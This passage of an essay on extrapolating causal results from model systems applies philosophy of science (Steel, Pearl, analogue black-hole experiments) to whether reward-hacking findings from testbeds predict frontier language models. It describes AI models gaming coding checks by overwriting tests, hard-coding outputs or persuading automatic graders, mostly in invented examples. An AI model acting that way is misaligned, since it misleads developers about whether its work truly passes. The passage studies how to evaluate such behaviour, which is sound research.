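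A further objection is that researchers usually study mechanisms under tight laboratory control, and the results may not hold elsewhere. In the laboratory, St John's wort stimulates enzymes that help to break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet a clinical study suggested that it didn't lower the concentrations of androgenic steroids, presumably because something in the body compensated. This is a reason to measure a stage of the mechanism in the intact target wherever possible, and as near to the outcome as possible. Another objection is that mechanisms can have paradoxical effects. Drugs against epilepsy, for example, sometimes cause seizures. Such effects violate the theorem's condition that all paths push the same way, so Steel's method doesn't justify an extrapolation when researchers know of them. Unknown paradoxical effects are just as much a problem for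 every other way of extrapolating.

Howick and colleagues' last objection is that Steel does not escape the circle. Researchers learned from a study that included humans that phase I is similar in rats and humans, and they learned about phase II from human material as well. Howick and colleagues argue that if every comparison requires studying the target, the rats are redundant.

But the human evidence in this case covered only part of the chain. Howick and colleagues complain that the evidence for preferring rats to mice came from human blood samples and involved no clinical outcomes. The rats were still needed because samples and cell cultures showed what aflatoxin does to human molecules, while the rat experiments showed that the same sort of damage ends in tumours. The paper on pharmacology describes the general pattern: a correlation in humans may be due to something else, such as a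 virus, and similarity to an animal proves little on its own, but the two can make a strong case when combined with a well-established effect in the animal. The redundancy charge succeeds only where evidence from the target covers the whole chain from cause to outcome.

Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms often helps by warning against an extrapolation. It should be better at this than at justifying one, because an extrapolation fails if the influence does not pass a true bottleneck in the target, whatever the other stages are like. If the influence does pass, researchers still have to consider the remaining stages and any route around the bottleneck.

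### Explaining an effect and predicting one

Khosrowi accepts that Steel's method works for aflatoxin but doubts that the example is typical. The people in question had already eaten aflatoxin, and some already had liver cancer. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin, alone or together with hepatitis B, had caused these cancers. Khosrowi calls this *attributive extrapolation*. In *predictive extrapolation*, researchers want to know what an intervention would do in a target where nobody has tried it yet. Governments considering a new policy are usually in this position.

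The difference affects what evidence is available. For aflatoxin, studies of human populations showed that exposed people had a higher risk of liver cancer even after allowing for hepatitis B infection. No such data can exist for an untried intervention. In the bed-net example, let $X$ be the number of nets distributed, $Z$ the number properly installed and $Y$ the rate of malaria. In a place that has never had nets, $X$ and $Z$ are zero for everyone, so

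$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Z] = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] = \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

These equations hold regardless of how people would use the nets, so we can't use them to tell whether the chain $X \to Z \to Y$ would operate there. Handing out nets to find out would bring back the circularity.

Khosrowi's argument applies to observational statistics, and the best reply is to use other evidence. Researchers could expose mosquitoes caught in the target area to a treated net, and ask local people what they would do with free nets. Khosrowi suggests both, and grants that Steel's method can avoid the circle in many cases. The aflatoxin research included experiments of this kind. Scientists could have exposed human cells to aflatoxin in a dish even if nobody had ever eaten any.

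Such evidence works best for parts of a mechanism that researchers can isolate. Interviews are less dependable, because people may overestimate how well they would follow instructions, or give whatever answer they think will get them the nets. They also can't foresee some effects, such as Khosrowi's example of how deworming affects children's achievement at school.

Prediction is also difficult because an intervention can change the mechanism it acts on, a problem Steel himself discusses. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, both landowners and poor labourers were better off. But landowners now had to harvest the first crop quickly to make room for the second, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire people. Labourers lost wages, and landowners cut back on the feasts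 and bonuses they had used to secure labourers' loyalty. Even an accurate study of the village economy before the project would have described relationships that the project then broke up.

Questions about reward hacking can be attributive or predictive. If a finished language model cheats on coding tests, its developers are asking an attributive question when they ask whether a flawed reward caused the cheating, and they can look for evidence in the training records. The engineers with the new penalty face a predictive question, because they haven't yet trained their model with it. The penalty also influences the policy throughout training, so it may change how hacking arises as well as how often.

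### What a user of the method has to establish

Anyone who wants to justify an extrapolation in this way has to meet six conditions:

1. Experiments on the model establish the entire effect, from the intervention to the final outcome, as well as the stages in between.
2. There are independent grounds for saying where the two systems are likely to differ. For rats and people, these come from what biologists know about other mammals. For a new kind of system there may be no well-studied relatives, and the choice of stages is then largely a guess.
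3. Every path to the outcome runs through the stages at which the user compares the systems, or a serious search has found no other path.
4. The user can measure those stages in the target, or in some part of it, by the same method as in the model and without first carrying out the whole intervention.
5. All the paths push the outcome in the same direction.
6. The intervention doesn't create or destroy paths in the target, and if it acts on an intermediate stage, that stage is similar in both systems.

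Meeting all six justifies a conclusion about the direction of an effect. Its size may still differ greatly between the two systems, because they can share every link in a causal chain but vary widely in how strongly they respond to a change at each link.

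## Can a result be recalculated for a target that differs in known ways?

Someone who knows where two systems differ can sometimes correct for the difference and calculate the size of an effect in the target. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when this is possible. They call an effect *transportable* if researchers can compute it for the target by combining experiments on the model system with purely observational data from the target. They complain that researchers list many threats to external validity but seldom state the assumptions that would justify carrying a result over.

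### The transport formula

In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and average over the ages of New Yorkers:

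$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

$P$ denotes probabilities in Los Angeles and $P^*$ probabilities in New York. The letter $x$ is a level of the treatment, $y$ a value of the outcome and $z$ an age group. The notation $\text{do}(x)$ means that an experimenter sets the treatment to $x$, rather than observing people who chose it. So $P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)$ is the probability of $y$ among people in Los Angeles in age group $z$ who receive $x$ in the trial, and $\sum_z$ means summing over all age groups. The only data the researchers need from New York is $P^*(z)$, the share of its residents in each age group. The left-hand side is the probability of $y$ in New York if everyone there received $x$.

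A *selection diagram* records the assumptions behind such a calculation. Researchers draw arrows from causes to effects, then add a node $S$ with an arrow to every variable that may be determined differently in the two populations. Here $S$ points to age but not to the outcome, because the researchers assume that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations. If they knew nothing about how the populations compare, they would have to draw an arrow from $S$ to every variable and couldn't carry over any results.

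The formula is valid if researchers have measured the weighting variable $Z$ in both populations, the treatment doesn't affect $Z$, and knowing which population a person comes from doesn't help predict the outcome once researchers know $z$ and have set the treatment.

Data alone can't show that the last condition holds. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency, which depends on age but doesn't affect treatment or outcome, and didn't record age. New Yorkers' scores differ from those of people in Los Angeles. If New Yorkers are no older and merely learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without correction, but if they are older, it has to be corrected. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the researchers have to know from another source where the difference comes from.

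### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a coding testbed contains two kinds of task. In the first, the model can overwrite the tests that check its code so that they always pass. In the second, it can hard-code the answers by writing a program that returns the expected outputs without computing them. A mitigation cuts the hack rate, the share of attempts in which the model cheats, by 60 percentage points on the first kind and by 10 points on the second.

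Applying the formula once with the mitigation and once without, and subtracting, gives the overall cut in the target,

$$\Delta^* = \sum_z \Delta(z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $\Delta(z)$ is the cut on tasks of kind $z$ and $P^*(z)$ is the share of such tasks in the target. The testbed has an 80/20 mix of the two kinds, so its overall cut is $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 10 = 50$ points. In a target with a 20/80 mix, the same mitigation should achieve only $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 10 = 20$.

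Now suppose the mitigation raises hard-coding by 5 points in the target, perhaps because it teaches the model to avoid only the more conspicuous kind of cheating. The true cut is then $0.2 \times 60 - 0.8 \times 5 = 8$ points.

| | Cut on overwriting tasks | Cut on hard-coding tasks | Mix | Overall cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed | 60 | 10 | 80/20 | 50 |
| Target, same effects | 60 | 10 | 20/80 | 20 |
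| Target, hard-coding rises | 60 | −5 | 20/80 | 8 |

A developer who reweights the testbed's results will get 20 in both of the last two cases, however carefully they measure the mix of tasks. Of the 42 points between the testbed's result and the true one, 30 come from the mix, which reweighting can correct for. The other 12 come from a change in how the mitigation works, which reweighting can't detect. In a selection diagram, the difference in mix is an arrow from $S$ to the kind of task, and the change in how the mitigation works is an arrow from $S$ to hacking.

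The developer also has to sort tasks by the loophole they contain, not by the hack the model commits, because a mitigation may push a model from one hack to another. The mix of hacks is then partly a result of the mitigation. For such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim replace $P^*(z)$ with $P^*(z \mid \text{do}(x))$, the mix that would exist in the target under the mitigation, which is harder to determine.

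Khosrowi distinguishes three ways populations can differ: in how variables are distributed, how strongly they act, and which causal paths exist. Reweighting corrects only for differences in distribution. If smaller classes raise pupils' performance more when teachers are good, a school district can adjust the experiment's result for the quality of its own teachers, but only if teacher quality changes the effect of class size as much there as it did in the experiment.

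### When the effect itself changes

Differences in the mix of participants often explain less of the variation between results than one would hope. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Prediction intervals that should have contained the second result 95 per cent of the time did so less often. Some adjusted intervals did worse than unadjusted ones because the methods underestimated the remaining uncertainty. These laboratories were trying to follow identical procedures, unlike the developers of a testbed and a frontier model.

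Jin and colleagues also found that, measured in standard deviations, the change in how an effect worked was usually no larger than the change in the observed mix. The observed change could therefore be used to set a rough limit on the hidden one. But they expect this to hold only where populations differ in many small, random ways, and they warn against relying on it if, say, one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people. Simulator agents and frontier models differ by design, so the limit probably doesn't apply to them.

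A similar problem arises in language model evaluation. Developers often use an automatic judge, a model that scores answers, and estimate from a sample how its scores relate to the outcome they care about. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that this relationship can change even if the prompts stay identical, because a new policy may write in a style that the judge scores more highly. The paper proposes measuring the true outcome for a sample of the new policy's answers and checking that the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate or decline to report a figure.

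A developer could check the invented mitigation in the same way, by trying it on the target and auditing a sample of hard-coding tasks. This would reveal the 5-point rise, but it would also be an experiment on the target. Running one for every kind of task would bring back the extrapolator's circle, which Khosrowi thinks such methods are likely to run into.

In *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Pearl (2018) answers a related complaint by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that transporting a result brings back the need for causal knowledge that randomised trials were designed to avoid. Pearl replies that this is a different kind of knowledge, since researchers may have no idea why patients choose a treatment but know a good deal about how they recruited people for the trial. Pearl also cites a proof that the method is complete, meaning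 that if it can't derive an exact formula from the assumptions in a diagram, no other method can without adding assumptions. This is a strong defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a developer find out whether the assumptions are true.

A developer might add an assumption about the form of the effect. Pearl (2019), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, observes that some results carry over only because of such constraints, which an ordinary selection diagram doesn't express. Suppose the invented mitigation lowers overwriting from 80 to 20 per cent of attempts in the testbed, and the developer has good reason to think that it blocks three-quarters of overwriting attempts however common they are. In a target that overwrites tests in 40 per cent of attempts, it should then lower the rate to 10 per cent, a cut of 30 percentage points instead of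 60.

Another option is to calculate a range. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) assume that mechanisms in the target differ from those in the model system by no more than a stated amount, and calculate an interval for the effect. In a much simpler version of this calculation, if the mitigation's effect on hard-coding differs between testbed and target by at most 15 points either way, and nothing else about its effects differs, the cut in the target lies between 8 and 32 points. If the developer can also rule out that the mitigation works better in the target, the range narrows to between 8 and 20. In tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, Felekis and colleagues' intervals contained the true value once the assumed limit was large enough to cover the real difference. Applying the example to a frontier model would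 require a justification for the 15-point limit.

### Support factors

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, arrives at much the same requirement without selection diagrams. A cause usually produces its effect only when other things, called *support factors*, are also present. For example, teaching mothers about nutrition does little for children if there is no food. Since people differ in their support factors, a treatment does more for some than for others, and a trial measures only the average. A second population will show the same average only if support factors are distributed there as they were in the trial, barring a numerical coincidence. In the transport formula, each combination of support factors would be one value of $z$.

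The penalty that the engineers are considering also needs a base policy that behaves acceptably as a support factor. In the traffic simulator, typical human driving was good enough. If a language model already exploited loopholes before reinforcement learning began, keeping it close to its starting point would help to preserve that behavior.

Cartwright adds that some combinations of support factors make a cause counterproductive, so it is better to look for a good mix than for the trial's mix. Developers have an advantage over governments here because they choose many of their training tasks. In the invented example, they could remove some of the tasks that invite hard-coding.

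Providing the obvious support factors may still not be enough. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu combined nutrition lessons for mothers with extra food, and malnutrition fell significantly. The World Bank funded a similar project in Bangladesh. After six years, malnutrition was as common in the project areas as elsewhere, although caregivers there knew more about nutrition. Families often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual ration, which went to someone else. Many mothers also had little say over meals, because men did the shopping and, in some households, the mother-in-law was in charge.

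The same action can amount to a different intervention in a new place, which Cartwright treats as a separate problem from missing support factors. The food supplied was *extra* food in India, but often not in Bangladesh. Something similar could happen with a mitigation that locks the test files. In a small testbed, locking them may remove every opportunity to tamper with the tests, while a more capable model might find a copy elsewhere or change the program that runs them. Cartwright (2013), in *Knowing what we are talking about*, therefore asks for evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in both places and that the new place has a complete set of support factors.

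### Hacks that no testbed includes

The formula needs a result for every kind of task in the target, so every relevant kind must have some chance of appearing in the study. Statisticians call this condition *positivity*. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) notes that positivity can be hard to verify from data and that researchers have to draw on knowledge of the subject.

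Suppose the target in the invented example has a third kind of task, in which the model can persuade an automatic grader to accept faulty code. The mix is now 20 per cent overwriting, 50 per cent hard-coding and 30 per cent persuasion, and no testbed includes persuasion. The first two kinds contribute $12 + 5 = 17$ points to the overall cut. The mitigation's effect on the third could in principle be anything from a 100-point cut to a 100-point rise, so the total lies between a cut of 47 points and a rise of 13, and the developer can't say whether the mitigation helps.

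*Transportability without positivity* (2023) criticises two common ways of dealing with such a gap. The developer can restrict the claim to the 70 per cent of tasks that the testbed covers, but that no longer answers the original question. Or the developer can ignore the kind of task and use the testbed's average, which is reasonable only if the kind makes little difference, and here the known effects are 60 and 10. The paper proposes combining statistics for the part that the study covers with a simulation model for the rest. For reward hacking, this could mean building a new testbed around persuasion, whose results would need their own justification.

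The formula can't account for some differences. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) explains that researchers can't adjust for a variable that completely separates the study from the target, such as the type of hospital when they apply results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. Network size is such a variable if every network in a testbed is small and the frontier model is large. The developer then has to assume that size doesn't alter the effect, or extend a trend from smaller networks to larger ones, which is risky if hacking can set in as abruptly as Pan and colleagues reported. A traffic simulator and a language model don't even share a kind of hack, so the formula can't turn the penalty's effect on commute times into a figure for the engineers. The formula is better suited to a coding testbed and a frontier model that writes code.

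Developers can sort tasks only by the loopholes they know about. Tasks with a loophole nobody has noticed end up in other categories. The shares still add up to 100 per cent, so the recalculated figure looks complete even though it doesn't account for that loophole.

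## Can an experiment on one system confirm a claim about another that nobody can check?

Some physicists study moving fluids to learn about black holes, which is a bigger extrapolation than from a traffic simulator to a language model. In the 1970s, Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit a faint thermal glow. Most theoretical physicists believe in this *Hawking radiation*, but nobody has observed it around a black hole. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, explains that a black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about a hundred million times colder than the microwave radiation that fills the universe, so that radiation would drown out the black hole's glow.

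In an *analogue experiment*, researchers study an accessible system to test a claim about an inaccessible one. If experiments on fluids can support a claim about black holes, experiments on testbeds might support claims about a frontier model even where nobody can measure the true reward.

### Sound that cannot escape

The physicist William Unruh proposed the fluid experiments in 1981. If a river sped up towards a waterfall until it flowed faster than sound travels through water, nobody upstream could hear a sound made beyond that point, because the current would carry it away faster than it could travel back. The place where the flow reaches the speed of sound is a horizon for sound, as the edge of a black hole is for light. Physicists call such a system a *dumb hole*, in the sense of "mute".

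The two systems also share their mathematics. Field (2021), in *The latest frontier in analogue gravity*, goes through the derivation, which starts from the conservation of mass and Newton's second law. The fluid must have no viscosity and no swirl, and its density must depend only on pressure. Adding a small disturbance to the flow, which represents a sound wave, then leads to a wave equation of the same form as the equation for a simple field near a black hole. Both equations contain a term that vanishes at the horizon:

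$$-(c_s^2 - v^2) \quad \text{in the fluid}, \qquad -\left(c^2 - \frac{2GM}{r}\right) \quad \text{near the black hole}.$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the flow, $c_s$ the speed of sound, $c$ the speed of light, $G$ the gravitational constant, $M$ the black hole's mass and $r$ the distance from its centre. Because the equations match, Unruh could repeat Hawking's calculation for sound. He predicted that a dumb hole would emit faint thermal sound, at a temperature proportional to how steeply the flow speed changes at the horizon.

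The first experiments followed in 2008. In 2011, a group measured surface waves in a water tank and found a spectrum that agreed with Hawking's prediction. In 2016, Jeff Steinhauer reported the quantum form of the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas that behaves like a fluid. Steinhauer looked for correlations between pairs of sound particles on opposite sides of the horizon. Nobody could do this with a black hole, since one particle of each pair would be inside it. Field cautions that experiments rarely, if ever, meet all the conditions of the derivation.

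### From matching equations to evidence

Matching equations alone don't make the fluid evidence about the black hole. The same equation can describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit, and we trust that comparison because we can test both. The fluid is relevant because the calculation for sound shares a weakness with Hawking's. If we follow Hawking's radiation back to the horizon, its wavelength shrinks below the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail. The calculation for sound relies on wavelengths shorter than the distance between atoms, where a fluid is no longer continuous. In the fluid, researchers can check whether the emission occurs anyway.

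Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that detecting an analogue of Hawking radiation in several kinds of fluid could confirm that black holes emit Hawking radiation. They rely on a *universality argument*, a reason to think that an effect doesn't depend on a system's small-scale makeup. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had supplied one in 2005 by calculating that small-scale physics hardly alters the radiation under certain conditions.

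With the philosopher Stephan Hartmann, they later turned this into a probability model. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, consider a shared principle $S$ (small-scale physics doesn't matter), a claim $T$ about the target and evidence $E$ from the laboratory. The evidence bears on the target only through the principle. Let $x$ be the prior probability of $S$. Let $t_1$ and $t_0$ be the probabilities of $T$ if $S$ is true and if it is false, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the corresponding probabilities of $E$. Then

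$$P(T \mid E) - P(T) = \frac{x(1-x)\,(t_1 - t_0)\,(e_1 - e_0)}{x e_1 + (1-x) e_0}.$$

The evidence raises the probability of the target claim if the principle makes both the evidence and the claim more likely, and if the principle is neither certain nor impossible. If physicists were already sure that small-scale physics doesn't matter, they would learn nothing more about black holes from seeing the effect in a fluid.

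### An invented example with a testbed

Suppose the shared principle is that agents of any kind tend to find and exploit flaws in a proxy reward as training continues, and the target claim is that a particular frontier model will do so. Suppose also that the principle has a prior probability of 0.5, and that the target claim has a probability of 0.8 if the principle is true and 0.3 if it is false. The prior probability of the target claim is then $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$.

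Researchers now observe hacking in a simulator. They would have expected this with probability 0.9 if the principle is true and 0.4 if it is false. The probability of the principle rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.69,$$

and the probability of the target claim to $0.69 \times 0.8 + 0.31 \times 0.3 \approx 0.65$.

But suppose the researchers built the testbed to produce hacking, for instance by planting an obvious loophole. Hacking would then have a probability of 0.8 even if the principle were false, so observing it would raise the probability of the target claim only to about 0.56.

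| Case | Probability of the evidence if the principle is true / false | Target claim before | Target claim after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking was not a foregone conclusion | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Testbed built to produce hacking | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Three independent testbeds like the one in the top row | 0.9 / 0.4 each | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Target claim equally likely with or without the principle | 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

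Seven independent testbeds built to produce hacking would provide only as much support as one in which hacking was not certain in advance. Independence is also hard to achieve. When several testbeds use the same simulator code or starting model, the models trained in them may hack for the same reason, specific to that code or starting model. Those testbeds would then provide less support than the same number of independent ones.

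Adding testbeds has a limit as well. Dardashti and colleagues prove that the total gain can never exceed $(1-x)(t_1 - t_0)$, which is 0.25 in this example. Even an endless series of successes would therefore leave the probability of the target claim at 0.80, because the frontier model might be an exception to a generally true principle. With their illustrative values, three or four successful experiments came close to the limit. This result is hard to reconcile with Thébault's suggestion that analogue experiments might one day provide conclusive support, though the published version of his paper has "substantial" instead of "conclusive".

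### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019) argue in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that experiments on fluids cannot confirm that real black holes radiate. Such experiments may show that anything our current theory of black holes describes correctly will radiate. But whether real black holes radiate depends on whether the theory describes them correctly, which nobody can check and which experiments on fluids cannot establish.

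They raise the same objection to the probability model. Letting the target claim depend on the shared principle already assumes that black holes probably belong to the same class as fluids. They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist believes that anything with the right organisation is conscious, perhaps even the population of China as a whole, while a dualist doubts it. Observing thousands of conscious humans might make the functionalist more confident about China, but the dualist will object that observing individual humans doesn't address the question. The bottom row of the table represents the dualist's position, in which no amount of evidence from the model system changes confidence in the target claim.

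Evans and Thébault reply in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* that all inductive reasoning has to treat its hypothesis as possible, because someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never gain confidence in it. If this is the circularity that Crowther and colleagues have in mind, their objection would rule out all learning from experience. Evans and Thébault also describe how scientists came to understand nuclear reactions inside stars. Nobody can manipulate a star's core, and its light doesn't reach us directly, but particle accelerator measurements and observations of stars' surfaces together supported the theory well before anyone detected neutrinos from the Sun's core.

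This answers the broad objection but not a narrower one. Evidence from one system bears on the other only if the target claim depends on the shared principle, and giving that claim a probability above zero doesn't make it depend on the principle. For stars, there is strong reason to assume a dependence, because nuclei in an accelerator are of the same kind as nuclei in the Sun. A fluid and a region of spacetime have no such common nature. A universality argument also helps only if its conditions hold in the target, and Crowther and colleagues note that Unruh and Schützhold's calculation assumes a preferred frame of reference at very small scales, which conventional experiments have made doubtful.

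### Resemblance that does not depend on the theory

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, agree with Crowther and colleagues that universality arguments don't justify much confidence, since nobody has shown that black holes meet the conditions. But they disagree that fluids are therefore uninformative. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains by comparing the dark shapes on its surface with shadows on Earth. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon too, which was not well confirmed at the time, yet it would be strange to say the shadows were no evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), adds that researchers use familiar cultures to support hypotheses about the human past, which is just as inaccessible.

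Their alternative is the philosopher Mary Hesse's theory of *material analogy*, which sets three conditions. Researchers must be able to recognise the similarities without relying on the theory under test, the similarities must be relevant to the predicted effect, and there must be no known or expected difference that would undermine the comparison. Nappo and Cangiotti argue that dumb holes meet all three. Dumb holes and black holes both have a stable horizon, waves that approach it and a maximum speed for those waves, and in both, unknown or different physics takes over at short wavelengths. Physicists accept these similarities whether or not they trust Hawking's calculation. But the similarities are few, and nobody knows of a common causal mechanism, so Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that the experiments offer only limited support.

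This position seems the most reasonable of the three, though it relies heavily on the absence of a known critical difference. Physicists have no theory of what happens near a black hole's horizon at the shortest wavelengths, so they could easily miss a critical difference, a weakness this position shares with simple induction.

The two camps also give experimenters different advice. Dardashti and colleagues derive from their model that researchers learn more from a fluid whose physics is uncertain than from one they understand well. Nappo and Cangiotti object that nobody can interpret a result in a medium they don't understand, and recommend making the experiment more like the target. These positions conflict less if we separate uncertainty about the result from uncertainty about the equipment. The designers of a good testbed for reward hacking would not know in advance whether agents will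 hack, but they would understand the simulator well enough to rule out a software error as the explanation for the result.

### A universality argument for reward hacking

A universality argument for reward hacking would have to show that it doesn't matter whether an agent drives cars or writes text. Several theorems about proxy rewards look promising because their conditions don't refer to what the agent is made of. Researchers also have better access to frontier models than to black holes, so they may be able to check some of these conditions. The theorems differ greatly in whether they support claims about the existence of hacking, its direction as training continues, or the threshold at which it begins.

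*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general result. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot just picks a set of rooms, no choice that scores higher on the proxy scores lower on the true reward. The pair becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic half of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

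Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or that rank them all equal (a true reward that treats all policies alike is also trivially safe). The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

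where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ measures how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, counting later occasions for less. Unless the two sets of weights agree in direction, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, with weights of $(1, 0)$ for the proxy and $(1, 1)$ for the true reward, doing one unit more of the first action and two units less of the second raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1.

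The theorem applies to both traffic agents and language models, but it shows only that a bad trade exists. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that training takes, so the trade may be one that no training run ever finds. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the standard too strict because it rules out nearly every proxy, including those that work well in practice. The result also fails when the choice of policies is limited. According to a corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), any finite set of policies has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided the policies' values of $F^{\pi}$ don't all lie on one line. Even then, a developer may not have found such a proxy.

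### Why more optimisation can eventually hurt

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a conclusion about the direction in which utility changes. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the proxy leaves out at least one. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another, and an optimiser takes resources from whatever the proxy omits. If no attribute can go to an extreme while overall utility stays above a fixed level, and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

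Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 17.6. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero.

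This resembles the rise and fall that Pan and colleagues saw when they trained a Riverraid agent for longer, but the theorem doesn't specify where utility starts to fall. If diversity and well-being mattered twice as much, utility would peak when revenue and engagement reached about 3.2 instead of 5, even with the same proxy and resource limit. A system that started beyond its peak would do harm from the beginning. The point at which harm begins in a testbed therefore depends on the starting point and on how much the omitted attributes matter, both of which may differ in a frontier model.

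The assumption of a fixed resource limit is also doubtful for agents that are still learning. An unskilled agent can often improve in every respect at once, as Pan and colleagues' larger Riverraid networks did. A language model's longer answer may take more of the reader's time, but a better understanding of the question need not use up anything. The theorem concerns the long run, and a developer may stop training well before then.

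### Stopping points and penalties

Karwowski and colleagues come closest to a threshold in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it. The proxy and the true reward can each be represented as a direction in the space of possible behaviour, with an angle $\theta$ between them. At first, training can move straight towards higher proxy reward. When it reaches the boundary of what is possible, it has to turn and follow that boundary. A step at an angle $\varphi$ from the proxy's direction is at most $\varphi + \theta$ away from the direction of the true reward, so it is sure to help as long as

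$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ.$$

If the two rewards are 30 degrees apart, training is safe until its steps turn 60 degrees away from the proxy. Stopping by this rule prevented any fall in true reward in all of the paper's tests. But it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type, because it often stopped training long before hacking would have begun. To apply the rule to a frontier model, developers would need a limit on $\theta$ for that model, which a traffic simulator can't supply. Even in the paper's own environments, computing the rule exactly was infeasible, so the tests used an approximation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this paper and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's among works on limiting optimisation power. They are probably more useful for that than for predicting when hacking begins.

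Another theorem concerns the penalty that language model developers commonly use, the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when a proxy reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no more true reward than the starting model.

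A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a proxy reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could give an answer with a reward above one million in 0.1 per cent of cases and otherwise behave as before. This adds at least about 1,000 to the average proxy reward, but the divergence is only

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.02.$$

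If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same policy would have a divergence of about 1,000, and the penalty would discourage it. Kwa and colleagues find that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and some further assumptions hold, relaxing the penalty lets the true reward rise. Their result shows that the penalty can fail, but not at what point it starts to fail or whether training will find the policies that make it fail. Researchers can examine the result's main condition, heavy-tailed errors, in the target. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors.

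### What remains for a testbed to confirm

None of the four results plays quite the role for reward hacking that Unruh and Schützhold's calculation was supposed to play for Hawking radiation. If a theorem's conditions clearly hold in the target, the conclusion follows without any experiment, so $x$ is 1 in the probability model and the testbed adds nothing. If the conditions are in doubt, a testbed designed to meet them is no evidence that a frontier model meets them.

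A testbed can support a principle that is neither proved nor obvious, such as the claim that ordinary training tends to find the bad trades that Skalse and colleagues prove to exist. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents are evidence for this claim, because they learned to stop a car on the highway ramp without anyone showing them that policy. How much this evidence supports a claim about frontier models depends on how similarly the two kinds of system search for policies. The traffic agents began with random behaviour, while a frontier model begins with habits learned from vast amounts of human text, which could steer it away from some exploits and towards others. This may be what Nappo and Cangiotti call a critical difference.

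## What does biology's debate over model organisms say about choosing a stand-in?

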